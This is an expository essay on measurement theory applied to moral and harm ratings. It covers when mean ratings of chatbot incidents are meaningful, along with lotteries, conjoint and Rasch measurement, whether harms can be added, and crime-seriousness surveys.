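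The realistic range of 0.15 to 0.20 does not readily apply to harm scales, because it describes people rating their own lives on eleven numbered steps. A harm scale usually has fewer categories with verbal labels, and its top category may have no upper limit. If the step into "severe" is ten times as large as each of the other three steps, the index is about 0.69, far above the values that people gave for life satisfaction. In small samples, even an index within the life satisfaction range can affect which total is higher. In the two-chatbot example, the codes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 have an index of only 0.19 but make the totals equal, and slightly more uneven codes reverse the order.

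People can place five labels on a line even if the attribute has no distances for the line to represent, and this weakness of the slider task matters more for harm than for happiness. As a better check, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and then report the actual figures, which gave an index of about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. This is good evidence that people use rating scales fairly evenly when there is a quantity to rate. But it cannot show that harm is such a quantity, and nobody has an independent measurement of harm to compare with the ratings. An AI judge that rates responses from 1 to 5 would need its own test, because results about how people space categories don't show how a model spaces them.

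It therefore seems reasonable to trust a large difference in mean moral ratings when one group's ratings nearly dominate the other's, and to distrust a small difference when the groups differ mainly in their extreme ratings. A comparison between a cautious chatbot and an erratic one is likely to be the second kind.

### Analyzing and reporting Likert-style ratings

The share of ratings in each category is the most useful result an analyst can publish. Readers can use the shares to find the median, count the worst cases, check for dominance and try any recoding, none of which they can do with a mean alone. For C and D, the shares show that D receives far more top and bottom ratings than C. Most users would want to know this before asking which chatbot is better on average.

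Some rank-based significance tests are unsuitable for ordinal ratings. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired ratings, such as two designs rated by the same person. It subtracts one rating in each pair from the other and then ranks the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5, which an ordinal scale does not support. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found 61 uses of this test on paired ratings. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, for separate groups, and the Friedman test, for repeated ratings, use only order. An evaluator who shows the same prompts to two chatbots has paired data and could easily choose the signed-rank test by mistake.

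Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which include ordered probit and have "mixed" versions that allow for several ratings by the same person. Only 10 of the 28 predictive models in their sample were of this kind. These models estimate the thresholds between categories instead of assuming equal steps, and can predict the share of ratings in each category, which the analyst can compare with the data. The analyst should allow the groups to have different variances, as in the table above. Bond and Lang's objection still applies to the hidden means. It is safer to report the predicted shares and which group has the higher hidden median, because no increasing transformation of the hidden scale changes either.

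If the mean is the statistic that matters, the analyst can check whether the result holds when the scale is recoded. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest running the usual analysis first, then reporting whether any increasing recoding changes the sign or significance of the result and, if so, how unequal the steps between ratings must be for that to happen. They provide software for this. For two groups on a five-point scale, one sentence is enough: "C has the higher mean unless the step from 4 to 5 is at least 1.9 times as large as each of the other steps." A reader who knows the form and the raters can then judge whether the last step is likely to be that large.

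A recent AI evaluation combines mean ratings with a method that needs only order. In *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write peer-review comments that authors can act on. Three experienced reviewers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate comments from nine systems on 50 papers. The new model had the highest mean for actionability, 3.46, and GPT-5-chat came second with 3.38. This gap is small enough that modestly unequal steps between scale points might reverse it, but the two means alone cannot show whether they would. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat choose the more actionable of two comments for 105 papers. It chose the new model's comment over its own in 60 cases (57.1%). That count does not depend on how a five-point scale is coded, but it could still be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed 105 times gives a split at least this uneven about one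 time in six.

Mean ratings and direct comparisons do not always agree. The same judge gave DeepReviewer-14B a higher mean rating for actionability than DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.23 against 3.13) when it rated comments one at a time, but preferred DeepSeek's comment in 57.1% of direct comparisons. Unequal steps between rating points could explain this, but so could a judge that applies different standards when it sees two comments together. Win rates also do not guarantee a ranking. Qwen-3-32B beat an earlier version of the new model on 55 papers, that version beat a system called MARG on 53, and MARG beat Qwen on 53. These margins are small enough to be chance, but mean ratings can't form a cycle like this, because numbers always have an order even if the judge's comparisons don't.

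## Differences: when one moral gap can be called larger than another

Whether a comparison of means stays the same after recoding often depends on which of two gaps on the scale is larger. Suppose a rater gives a lie a 1, a theft a 2 and an assault a 6. The gap between theft and assault is then four times the gap between lie and theft. Recoding the ratings as 1, 5 and 6 keeps their order but makes the gap between lie and theft the larger one, so order alone doesn't determine which gap is larger. An interval scale does, because it fixes the ratios of differences.

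A researcher who claims an interval scale needs evidence that the differences between the numbers match some relation among the acts themselves. Psychologists and economists have tried four kinds of evidence: direct judgments of which gap is larger, choices among lotteries, trade-offs between two factors, and patterns in the ratings.

### Asking which step is larger

The simplest approach is to ask the rater, "Is the assault worse than the theft by more than the theft is worse than the lie?" The answers put pairs of acts in order instead of single acts. Narens and Luce date the mathematics of such orderings to Hölder's work of 1901. Differences between numbers can represent the answers if five conditions hold:

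- **Order.** The steps form a transitive ranking, and the rater can compare any two of them.
- **Reversal.** If one step up is larger than another, then going back down it is the larger drop.
- **Adjoining steps.** Suppose the step from lie to theft is at least as large as the step from insult to fraud, and the step from theft to assault is at least as large as the step from fraud to arson. Then the step from lie to assault is at least as large as the step from insult to arson.
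- **Solvability.** Inside any step there is an act that marks off a part equal to any given smaller step.
- **The Archimedean condition.** Enough copies of even a tiny step, laid one after another, exceed any other step.

The procedure resembles measuring a room with a short stick. The rater takes the step from lie to theft as the unit, looks for an act worse than the theft by the same amount, and repeats this from each new act until she reaches the assault. If the assault comes four units above the theft, the values are 0 for the lie, 1 for the theft and 5 for the assault. The rater is adding steps between acts, not the harms of the acts. The steps from lie to theft and from theft to assault add up to the step from lie to assault, whether or not a theft and an assault together have a definite total of harm.

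Raters could fail some of these conditions, particularly the one about adjoining steps, so consistent answers are evidence of structure. But they don't show whether the rater is comparing differences or ratios. Suppose she thinks of the lie, the theft and the assault as having seriousness 1, 4 and 10. The differences are 3 and 6, so the step from theft to assault is larger. The ratios are 4 and 2.5, so a rater who understands "how much worse" as "how many times worse" will call the step from lie to theft larger. Her answers will still satisfy all five conditions, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between logarithms. Two raters could therefore agree about the seriousness of every act, both satisfy all five conditions, and still disagree about which step is larger.

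A rater may also say which of two gaps is larger when the question has no answer, because she has to tick a box. In the discussion below *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, a 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader gives the example of three hotels. Hotel B is better than hotel A because it has a nice restaurant, and hotel C is better still because it also has a pool. Anyone can rank the hotels, but no one can tell from the ranking whether the restaurant or the pool is the larger improvement. Michell has the same worry about depression, and it applies equally to the steps from lie to theft and from theft to assault. If the rater's answers are arbitrary, they should start to violate the condition on adjoining steps once there are enough acts to compare, so a study with only three acts is nearly useless as a test.

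### Choices among lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to compare differences without asking about them. Suppose someone judges that a theft for certain is exactly as bad as a lottery with a 0.2 chance of an assault and a 0.8 chance of a lie. Give the lie the value 0 and the assault the value 1, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. If the badness of a lottery is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, the theft has the value

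0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

The step from lie to theft is then 0.2 and the step from theft to assault is 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary but does not affect this ratio. Multiplying each value by 50 and adding 10 gives 10, 20 and 60, with steps of 10 and 40.

In general, let p be the chance of assault that makes the lottery as bad as the theft, and let u be the value of an outcome. Then u(theft) = p · u(assault) + (1 − p) · u(lie), and rearranging gives

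[u(theft) − u(lie)] / [u(assault) − u(theft)] = p / (1 − p).

The step from lie to theft is the smaller one exactly when p is below one half. An experimenter can therefore test a claim about which moral gap is larger by finding out which lottery someone considers worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such values exist, and are unique except for the choice of unit and zero, if a person's ranking of lotteries meets a few conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, so that for any three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as bad as the middle one. It must also satisfy independence, which means that if one prospect is worse than another, it stays worse when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Narens and Luce point out that this is not measurement from scratch, since it starts with numerical probabilities.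 Later theories, most famously Leonard Savage's, start with purely qualitative judgments instead.

Continuity may fail in moral cases. Someone may think that no chance of a murder, however small, is worth taking to prevent a lie. For that person no value of p balances the lottery, and the construction cannot begin. Even when it succeeds, the values may reflect attitudes to risk as well as the sizes of moral gaps. Erich Rast (2024) gives a standard example about money in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of the amount prefers $800 for certain, with a utility of 28.28, to a half chance of $2,000, with an expected utility of 22.36. The gamble's expected payoff is $1,000, so her choices track a curved function of the dollar amounts rather than the amounts themselves.

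With money we can see the curve, because the dollar amounts are known independently. With harm we cannot. Suppose a judge is very averse to severe outcomes and ranks lotteries by the expected cube of their harm. A theft with harm 0.585, on a scale where the lie has 0 and the assault has 1, has a cube of 0.2. She will therefore consider it exactly as bad as the 0.2 lottery and will satisfy every condition of the theorem. Yet for her the step in harm from lie to theft is 0.585 and the step from theft to assault only 0.415, which reverses the order that the lottery values suggest. (A similar objection arises in the dispute over whether such utilities measure well-being.)

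One response is that a rational person should rank lotteries by expected harm, so a judge who cubes the ratings is making a mistake. Arguments for this often describe how people lose by ignoring expected value, for example by always choosing the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Rast answers that these arguments already assume that outcomes have values on an interval or ratio scale, since expected value is undefined without one. The arguments may give good reasons to use expected value once such a scale exists, but they cannot show that one exists.

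An interval scale is enough to compare lotteries by expected value if each lottery includes all its outcomes. Its probabilities then add up to 1, so adding b to every outcome adds b to every lottery's expected value and leaves their order unchanged. He also suggests that expected value calls for a ratio scale, because moving the zero can change which of two outcomes comes out ahead, but his example multiplies one outcome by a probability of 0.1 and another by 0.7 and leaves out each lottery's other outcomes.

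### Trading damage against intention

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that an interval scale can be derived from order alone, without probabilities or judgments of differences. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies only to attributes that depend on at least two factors. Blame is a natural candidate because it depends on how much damage someone did and what they intended.

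Suppose a judge ranks nine cases in which someone damages a neighbor's car. The table gives each case a number that matches her ranking, with its base-2 logarithm in brackets. She considers cases with the same number equally blameworthy.

| Intention | Scratched car | Dented car | Wrecked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 (0) | 4 (2) | 8 (3) |
| Carelessness | 4 (2) | 16 (4) | 32 (5) |
| Malice | 8 (3) | 32 (5) | 64 (6) |

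In the main numbers, the two factors interact. Malice in place of an accident adds 7 to the blame for a scratch, 28 for a dent and 56 for a wreck, so an analyst might report that malice matters more when the damage is greater. The numbers in brackets give exactly the same ranking but show no interaction. In them, malice adds 3 in every column, and each entry is the sum of one number for damage (0, 2 or 3) and one for intention (0, 2 or 3).

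Not every ranking has such an additive version. One requirement is independence. If a dent is worse than a scratch after an accident, it must also be worse after carelessness or malice, and the order of intentions must likewise be the same for every kind of damage. Some moral factors, such as effort, violate this requirement. Greater effort makes a rescue more admirable but an assault more blameworthy, and no recoding can remove an interaction that reverses a factor's effect.

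A subtler requirement is the Thomsen condition, which Narens and Luce describe as canceling common terms. In the table, a careless scratch is as blameworthy as an accidental dent, and a malicious dent is as blameworthy as a careless wreck. If blame is a sum, then

scratch + carelessness = dent + accident,
dent + malice = wreck + carelessness.

Adding the two equations and canceling "dent" and "carelessness" from both sides gives

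scratch + malice = wreck + accident.

The judge must therefore find a malicious scratch exactly as blameworthy as an accidental wreck, as she does here. If she accepted the two equalities but thought the malicious scratch was worse, no numbers could make her ranking additive. Researchers often test a version called double cancellation, which replaces "equal" with "at least as blameworthy", so it does not depend on exact ties.

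But a table of nine cases is a weak test. Leaving ties aside, 42 rankings of a three-by-three table satisfy independence for a given order of rows and columns, and 36 of them also satisfy double cancellation. A judge who respected independence but otherwise answered at random would therefore pass double cancellation about 86% of the time. Larger tables are more demanding. Real judgments are noisy, though, so one failure may be a slip rather than evidence against additivity.

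The full theorem also needs an Archimedean condition and a solvability condition, which says that the experimenter can adjust one factor to make up for a change in the other. Narens and Luce explain that a limited form of solvability is enough, in which a matching level must exist only where one level gives too much and another too little. In the 1970s, researchers used this kind of matching to build approximate scales of loudness, adjusting the intensity of a sound in small amounts. Nobody can adjust a stranger's malice that finely in a written story, so the procedure is harder to carry out for blame.

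The table also shows that the judge's ranking does not by itself determine which of two steps is the larger difference in blame. In the accident row, the step from scratch to dent is 3 and the step from dent to wreck is 4 in the main numbers. In the logarithms, the steps are 2 and 1, which reverses their order. Narens and Luce treat the multiplicative and additive versions of conjoint measurement as equivalent. Physicists usually multiply, as when mass is density times volume, and social scientists usually add.

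We can tell from the judge's ranking which step outweighs more of the other factor. An accidental dent is as bad as a careless scratch, so going from a scratch to a dent offsets going from carelessness to an accident. An accidental wreck is less bad than a careless dent, so going from a dent to a wreck does not. In this sense, the step from scratch to dent is larger than the step from dent to wreck. This conclusion uses only the ranking, so it holds in both versions of the table. For many purposes this is the sense that matters, since people compare moral gaps largely to decide what should outweigh what.

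Conjoint measurement has had fewer applications in psychology than its supporters expected, and Günter Trendler considers it practically useless. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, nobody can determine the size of a quantity such as blame without an associated quantity as an indicator, which removes the method's supposed advantage. Michell, often a severe critic of psychological measurement, replies in *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019) that the method can test whether a psychological attribute is quantitative, even when people serve as the measuring instruments. An earlier reply to Trendler, *The cat came back* (2012), objects that he seems to confuse what must be true for measurement with what someone must know. Equal degrees of blame might exist before anyone can reliably identify them. Michell seems right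 in principle, because a judge's ratings could fail the cancellation tests, but Trendler's doubts have more force in practice, since a test that nobody can run precisely gives little support to a scale.

### Parallel lines in ratings of blame

The psychologist Norman Anderson thought that ratings could provide the evidence themselves. In his method, functional measurement, people rate every combination of two factors, and the researcher looks for a simple rule that describes how they combine the factors. For intention and damage the rule might be a weighted average,

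rating = w · (value of the intention) + (1 − w) · (value of the damage),

with a weight w between 0 and 1. If the rule is correct, then changing the damage from a scratch to a dent raises the rating by the same amount whatever the intention was. On a graph with damage along the bottom and one line for each intention, the lines are parallel.

Suppose a judge rates the blame for a scratch, a dent and a wreck as 2, 4 and 9 after an accident, 6, 8 and 13 after carelessness, and 9, 11 and 16 after malice. In all three cases, blame rises by 2 from scratch to dent and by 5 from dent to wreck. Anderson would take this as joint support for the premises that the judge combines intention and damage by adding or averaging, and that her ratings are a linear function of the blame she feels. If both are true, the steps of 2 and 5 put the three kinds of damage on an interval scale. The test would fail for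 a judge who completely forgave all accidents, because her ratings would rise with the damage after malice but stay the same after an accident.

In a chapter on how people judge recompense, Hommers and Anderson list studies from 1976 to 1985, by Leon, Surber, Grueneich and themselves, that support an averaging rule for how much punishment someone deserves. They write the rule as "Punishment = Intent + Damage", but the plus sign stands for averaging. Averaging and adding both produce parallel lines when people always know both the intention and the damage. The two rules make different predictions when one of these is missing. Suppose malice has the value 14 and a scratch has the value 4, with equal weights. Under adding, a judge who knows only about the malice should raise her rating from 14 to 18 when she learns about the scratch. Under averaging, she should lower it to 9. Support for Anderson's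 rule is therefore evidence about differences, and does not show that people add up harms.

Parallel lines do not prove both of his premises, because errors in the two can cancel. Suppose the blame felt by the judge in the conjoint table is the product of a number for damage and a number for intention. If she rates by the logarithm of what she feels, her ratings will be the numbers in brackets, which plot as parallel lines. Anderson would wrongly infer that she adds damage and intention and that her ratings are linear in the blame she feels.

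His best answer is to look beyond a single experiment. If people used the same rating form for many tasks, and their ratings formed parallel lines in some and fanned out in others, then a general tendency to rate logarithmically would be a poor explanation of the parallel cases. This is reasonable, but the support comes from the whole set of experiments and depends on people using the form the same way in each. Functional measurement therefore needs a stronger premise than conjoint measurement, which uses only the order of the responses. But functional measurement is more practical, since a researcher needs no exact matches and can average out some of the noise.

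The scale it produces also applies only to the question that people answered. Kupfer et al. (2026) argue in *Mental states* that blame and punishment can provoke retaliation, so people examine evidence about an agent's state of mind more stringently when they blame than when they praise. Judgments of praise depend more on actions and outcomes. People may also approve of an act but disapprove of the person's character. Evidence of equal steps in punishment ratings is therefore not evidence of equal steps in ratings of character or praise, still less of harm, where intention may not count at all.

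### Equal intervals in the numbers and in the attribute

Statistical models seem to offer a quicker way to an interval scale. In the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed and psychologists use for tests and questionnaires, the chance of a "yes" depends on the difference between two hidden numbers. Applied to moral judgments, let θ be the harmfulness of an incident and δ the leniency of a judge. The probability that the judge calls the incident harmful is

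e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

Software can estimate θ for each incident from the judges' answers. Once the formula is fixed, the model determines these estimates except for the choice of zero, so incidents at 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) argues that this equal spacing holds only for the estimates. It distinguishes the attribute in people's minds from the number line on which the model places it, and concludes that the estimates should be treated only as a ranking of incidents by that attribute.

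The same model can be rewritten so that equal steps in θ become unequal. If H stands for e^θ and L for e^δ, the odds of a "yes" are H/L, and the three incidents have values of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, with steps of 1.7 and 4.7. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no set of answers can favor one version over the other. Equal steps in θ mean that the odds of a "yes" increase by the same factor each time. If the model fits, this is a real regularity in the judges' answers, but whether equal factors correspond to equal amounts of harm is a further question.

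The objection is almost as old as experimental psychology. Gustav Fechner derived a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus by assuming that the smallest noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation. In 1882 Johannes von Kries objected that Fechner had merely declared unlike things equal. *Measurement and Mind* compares this problem with one in early thermometers. The physician Herman Boerhaave owned two made by Fahrenheit, one with mercury and one with alcohol. They had the same fixed points but disagreed in between because the liquids expand differently as they warm. Each could have equally spaced marks, but finding out which marks stood for equal steps in temperature apparently required a thermometer that already worked.

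*Measurement and Mind* uses simulated data to illustrate a further difficulty, known as the Rasch paradox. If each judge were perfectly consistent, saying "yes" to every incident above a personal threshold and "no" to every other, the answers would show only the order of incidents and thresholds. The model can estimate distances only because judges are inconsistent. It places two incidents close together if judges often disagree about them. So removing error, which ought to improve a measurement, removes the information about distance.

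Defenders of the Rasch model have conceded part of this. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting the model does not automatically provide a conjoint representation, but maintains that it could do so in principle. Researchers would still have to test the conditions, such as cancellation, that would make the representation true. A reader who commented on *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* makes the same point about scaling methods in general. These methods find the best numbers by assuming that a particular measurement model is correct, and they will produce numbers even if it is not. Vessonen, in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement*, argues that psychometrics and the representational theory are partial approaches that deal with different aspects of measurement,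 so a researcher can consistently use both.

The objection shows that a well-fitting model does not prove equal steps in harm, but it does not show that such steps are unknowable. Better evidence could come from comparing methods that depend on different assumptions, as Boerhaave did with thermometers. A researcher could take one judge and one set of acts and compare the gaps from direct judgments, lotteries and trade-offs. Caution could distort the lottery values, and a habit of thinking in ratios could distort the direct judgments, so close agreement between them would be hard to explain as an accident. If the methods gave different answers about which step was larger, at least one would be measuring something else.

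### Whether "better than" has one scale type

Rast reports two arguments from ordinary language about what kind of scale "good" belongs on. Daniel Lassiter places it on an interval scale because we say that one plan is "much better" or "slightly better" than another, which seems to compare differences. Andrés Soria-Ruiz goes further and argues for a kind of ratio scale, because we also say that one solution is "ten times better" than another.

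Rast replies that a ranking is enough to make sense of both expressions. If the worst of seven options scores 1/7, the next 2/7, and so on up to 7/7, we could call one option "much better" than another when their scores differ by at least 0.3. The best option is then much better than the fifth best, since 7/7 − 3/7 is about 0.57, but the third best is not, since 5/7 − 3/7 is about 0.29. How people talk therefore cannot show that the things they talk about have more than an order. He adds that it would be a mistake anyway to decide how to measure value based on how we speak.

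This defeats the argument from language, but ranks are a poor substitute for real differences. If a list contains only a lie, a theft and an assault, both steps are one rank. If we add blackmail, burglary and robbery between the theft and the assault, the second step becomes four ranks, although neither the theft nor the assault has changed. Someone who says that an assault is much worse than a theft is presumably not counting the entries between them.

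Rast argues that "better than" has no single scale type because it covers comparisons along many dimensions. Costs are compared on a ratio scale, so one investment can return 1.38 times as much as another. "Democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy" makes no literal sense, and he thinks changing the number to 2 or 10 does not help. Choosing bathroom tiles involves comparing their price, ease of replacement and looks, and he sees no evidence that looks support more than a ranking. He argues that the same is true of moral comparisons based on rules. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, but nobody can literally mean that it is three times better. Methods for eliciting preferences can force such judgments onto a ratio scale, but he thinks this doesn't show that the judgments had intensities to begin with.

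The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that one thing can be better than another even if it is impossible to measure how much better, and that some authors reserve "incommensurable" for such cases, where we can compare things ordinally but not cardinally. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) use the word for a more radical failure, in which neither of two things is better and they are not equally good either. Even an ordinal scale cannot then include both, and every method described above fails at its first condition.

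Rast makes a persuasive case that no general argument puts all moral comparisons on an interval scale, but his example of rules is less decisive than it looks. Keeping or breaking a promise has only two levels, so there is just one gap and no other of the same kind to compare it with. But people do weigh promises against other things. Someone might break a promise to prevent a broken arm but not to prevent a bruise. For that person, the moral gap between keeping and breaking the promise is larger than the gap between a bruise and no injury, and smaller than the gap between a broken arm and no injury. With enough consistent judgments like this, a conjoint table could have the rule as one factor and the amount of harm as the other. If someone would keep the promise no matter how much harm breaking it would prevent, there is no trade-off to observe, and her judgments can supply only an order.

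## Sums: what adding two harms requires, and the case of crime seriousness

Even a perfect interval scale of harm would not let a safety team add up the harm of a week's incidents. The zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, and moving it can change which of two totals is larger if they cover different numbers of incidents. For example, one incident rated 5 outweighs two incidents rated 2 each (5 against 4), but if the team adds 3 to every rating, the two incidents outweigh the one (10 against 8). Such totals are meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero.

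### Choosing a zero

Picking a zero and keeping to it is the simplest remedy, but not enough to make sums meaningful, as Nebel (2023) explains in *The Sum of Well-Being*. He writes about how good things are for a person, but much of his argument applies to harm. The Celsius scale's chosen zero is the freezing point of water, which is not an absence of temperature. If two systems are each at 2 degrees, the sum of 4 is their combined distance above freezing, not the sum of their temperatures. Similarly, the Mohs numbers for topaz and gypsum add up to the number for diamond, but nobody thinks that diamond's hardness is the sum of the other two.

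Philosophers have proposed several zero points for well-being, including the value of never existing, the value of a life that never gets better or worse, and the value of a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse. Each proposal rests on disputed assumptions, and the proposals may place zero at different levels.

Harm has a more obvious candidate for a zero point, an incident that harms nobody, but many rating forms don't code such an incident as 0. If category 1 on a form means "no harm" and the team adds up the codes, a chatbot with a thousand harmless incidents gets a total of 1,000. Coding that category as 0 fixes this, although the steps above it could still be the wrong size.

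Harms may be easier to add than levels of well-being. Nebel accepts that gains and losses can be added when their sizes are comparable, even if levels of well-being cannot. He compares an interval scale to a line with no origin, where we can add distances between points but not the points themselves. If a harm is a loss of well-being, it is a distance between two points on that line.

But this helps less than it seems to, because the size of a loss can depend on what else has happened. Suppose a woman's well-being is 10 with both eyes, 8 with one and 1 with neither. Losing the first eye lowers it by 2 and losing the second lowers it by 7, for a total loss of 9. A rater who considers "loss of sight in one eye" as a separate incident will rate it 2 each time, for a total of 4. The losses do add up, but ratings of each harm in isolation are the wrong numbers to add.

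### Extensive measurement

A sounder strategy is to derive the zero from how things combine. Extensive measurement, the standard way to construct a ratio scale, starts with concatenation, an operation that joins two things into one, such as laying two rods end to end. For harmful incidents, the natural operation is to let both happen. Raters then have to compare combinations of incidents, judging, for example, whether a leaked address and an insult together would be worse than a theft.

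Nebel states five axioms for rods. Applied to incidents, the first two require that raters can rank any two bundles of incidents and that their rankings are transitive. The third, associativity, requires that grouping not affect the ranking, so a leak combined with a bundle of an insult and a theft must be as bad as a bundle of the leak and the insult combined with the theft.

The fourth axiom, independence, is more demanding. If one bundle is worse than another, it must stay worse when the same incident is added to both. The example of the eyes shows how this can fail. Losing a hand may be worse than losing the sight of the left eye, but adding the loss of sight in the right eye to both may reverse the order, because the second bundle then leaves the person blind.

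The fifth is the Archimedean axiom, now applied to incidents instead of the steps between them. It requires that enough small harms together outweigh any large one. Someone who thinks no number of insults could be as bad as a death rejects this axiom.

If all five hold, there is a function u that gives worse bundles higher numbers and satisfies

u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b),

where a ○ b means that a and b both happen. The only admissible recoding is then multiplication by a positive number. To see why nobody can add 3 to every value, let u′ be u + 3. The joined incident has the value u(a) + u(b) + 3, but adding the two separate values gives u(a) + u(b) + 6. The new numbers no longer add up as the incidents do.

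The same equation also fixes the zero of the scale. If joining some incident e to any other makes things neither better nor worse, then u(a) + u(e) must equal u(a), so u(e) is 0. This zero is not chosen by convention, and it explains what "no harm" means on the scale. Ratios also have a definite meaning. "Twice as harmful as a leak" means "as harmful as two such leaks", just as a rod twice as long as another is as long as two copies of it end to end.

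The operation has to be a natural one, as the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out. Otherwise anyone could make any attribute additive by stipulation, for instance by declaring that "joining" topaz and gypsum produces diamond. People also have to have judged the combinations themselves. On an ordinary form, raters score one incident at a time. Their scores don't show how bad two incidents are together, so the sum of two scores is a guess.

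### Three ways to add well-being

Nebel looks for a natural concatenation for well-being and finds that every candidate commits its user to something controversial about what is good.

One way to define the sum of your well-being and mine is as the value of a single life that begins with a stretch as good as your whole life and continues with a stretch as good as mine. A stretch has zero well-being if adding it to a life makes no difference to how good the life is. This proposal requires that the value of a life depend only on how good each stretch is on its own. That rules out the view, which many people hold, that a life that improves is better than one with equally good stretches in the opposite order. It also rules out giving extra credit to an achievement because of the years of work behind it.

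The Archimedean axiom creates another problem, because it implies that for any life, however long and wonderful, some life made up entirely of barely worthwhile moments is better. We can drop this axiom and represent well-being with lists of numbers, but independence still causes trouble. Suppose we divide the wonderful life into equally good one-second stretches. If no amount of barely worthwhile time is better than the whole life, then even one of those seconds is better than any amount of barely worthwhile time, which is hard to believe.

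Another candidate joins whole lives, which avoids any assumption about how value adds up within a life. The lives could be lived side by side, as members of one population. But then some property of the population has to grow as lives are added, and Nebel considers three:

- If the property is how good the population is, the axioms hold only if a better population is always one with more total well-being. Egalitarians deny this, though many of them want to talk about total well-being too.
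- If it is how much well-being the population contains, the proposal comes close to assuming what it should explain. Nobody supposes that a large enough heap of feathers contains more density than an anvil.
- If it is how good the lives are for the people who live them, the axioms fail. When every life in one group is better than every life in another, the first group's lives are better for them, however many people the second group has.

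One person could instead live several lives in sequence, such as Britney Spears's and then Napoleon's, without remembering the first during the second. The value of the sequence would then belong to one person, as well-being should. But this may be impossible on some theories of personal identity, and it implies that anyone with a good life should want to repeat it as many times as possible. Order may matter here too. Spending one life working for justice and the next destroying that work seems worse than causing injustice first and then repairing it.

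The last candidate joins propositions, such as "you are happy now", that are good or bad for someone in the most basic way. Joining two means that both are true. This version allows the shape of a life to matter, because "your life goes downhill" can be a basic proposition with its own value. When two propositions interact, the method replaces them, and any new basic proposition they jointly imply, with equally good substitutes that do not interact. It assumes that, whatever the propositions and however many people they concern, such substitutes always exist for a single person. They may not exist if the most important goods in life consist in how its parts fit together.

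Nebel concludes that he does not know whether a sum of well-being exists. He allows that other concatenations may exist, but expects them to have controversial commitments of their own. The question matters to him partly because an interval scale seems too weak to sensibly compare populations of different sizes.

His difficulties with populations also apply to harm. If "worse" means worse for the world, then an additive scale of harm assumes that it makes no difference how harm is distributed among people. Twenty small injuries would have to be equally bad whether they fell on twenty people or all on one. A safety team may accept this assumption, but doing so is an ethical position that arithmetic alone cannot justify.

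### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value is not the sum of the values of their parts. Taking pleasure in an excellent activity, for example, may have more value than the pleasure and the activity have separately. Harms seem to interact in the same way. A leaked home address may do little harm, and so may an angry message, but a threat that quotes the recipient's home address is much worse than the sum of those two harms.

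Moore did not give up addition because of this. He held that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts plus a further value that arises from their combination. For the threat, this would be

harm = leak + message + fear of being found.

Adding an extra term makes sense if someone can identify the extra element and rate it independently. If the term is just whatever number makes the equation balance, every attribute is additive, and the claim that an attribute is additive has no content. Either way, the two original ratings are not enough, because a rater who scored the leak and the message on separate occasions had no reason to consider the fear they cause together.

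### Magnitude estimation and the seriousness of crime

Criminologists have been trying to add moral ratings for longer than anyone else. For decades the FBI's crime index was a count of seven types of offense, so a theft raised it as much as a murder. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang proposed weighting offenses by how serious people consider them. They collected ratings from university students, juvenile court judges and police officers. They scored a complicated event by adding the scores for its elements, such as the injury and the value of the stolen property.

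To get numbers that could be added, they used magnitude estimation, a method Stevens had developed for sensations such as loudness. The researcher gives one offense a number, perhaps 10, and asks people to rate others in proportion, with no upper limit. An offense that seems twice as serious should get 20, and one half as serious should get 5. Stevens believed that such answers form a ratio scale because people report ratios directly.

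The largest study of this kind was the National Survey of Crime Severity, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985 with Wolfgang as its first author. In 1977, interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a score of 10. Each person then rated other offenses from a pool of 204. Wolfgang and his coauthors rescaled the averages so that stealing one dollar would score 1. Some of the results are below.

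| Offense | Score |
|---|---|
| Stealing property worth $10 | 1.7 |
| Stealing property worth $100 | 3.6 |
| Stealing property worth $1,000 | 6.9 |
| Stealing property worth $10,000 | 10.9 |
| Bombing a public building, nobody hurt | 24.5 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
| Bombing a public building, one person killed | 43.9 |
| Bombing a public building, twenty people killed | 72.1 |

These scores rank the offenses reasonably, but adding them has strange consequences. Twenty-one thefts of $10 total 35.7, the same as a fatal stabbing. Ten thefts of $100 total 36, but one theft of $1,000 scores 6.9, so the seriousness of a thief's career depends heavily on whether the police record one large theft or ten small ones.

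The scores for deaths are just as hard to reconcile with addition. The first death in the bombing raises the score by 19.4, and the next nineteen together raise it by 28.2, or about 1.5 each. If every death added as much as the first, the bombing with twenty deaths would score 412.5. Nobody saw all 204 offenses, so different people may have rated the different bombings, and this produced some odd results, such as a bombing with twenty minor injuries scoring lower than one with a single minor injury. But every version of the form included the fatal stabbing and the bombing with twenty deaths, and respondents considered the bombing only about twice as serious.

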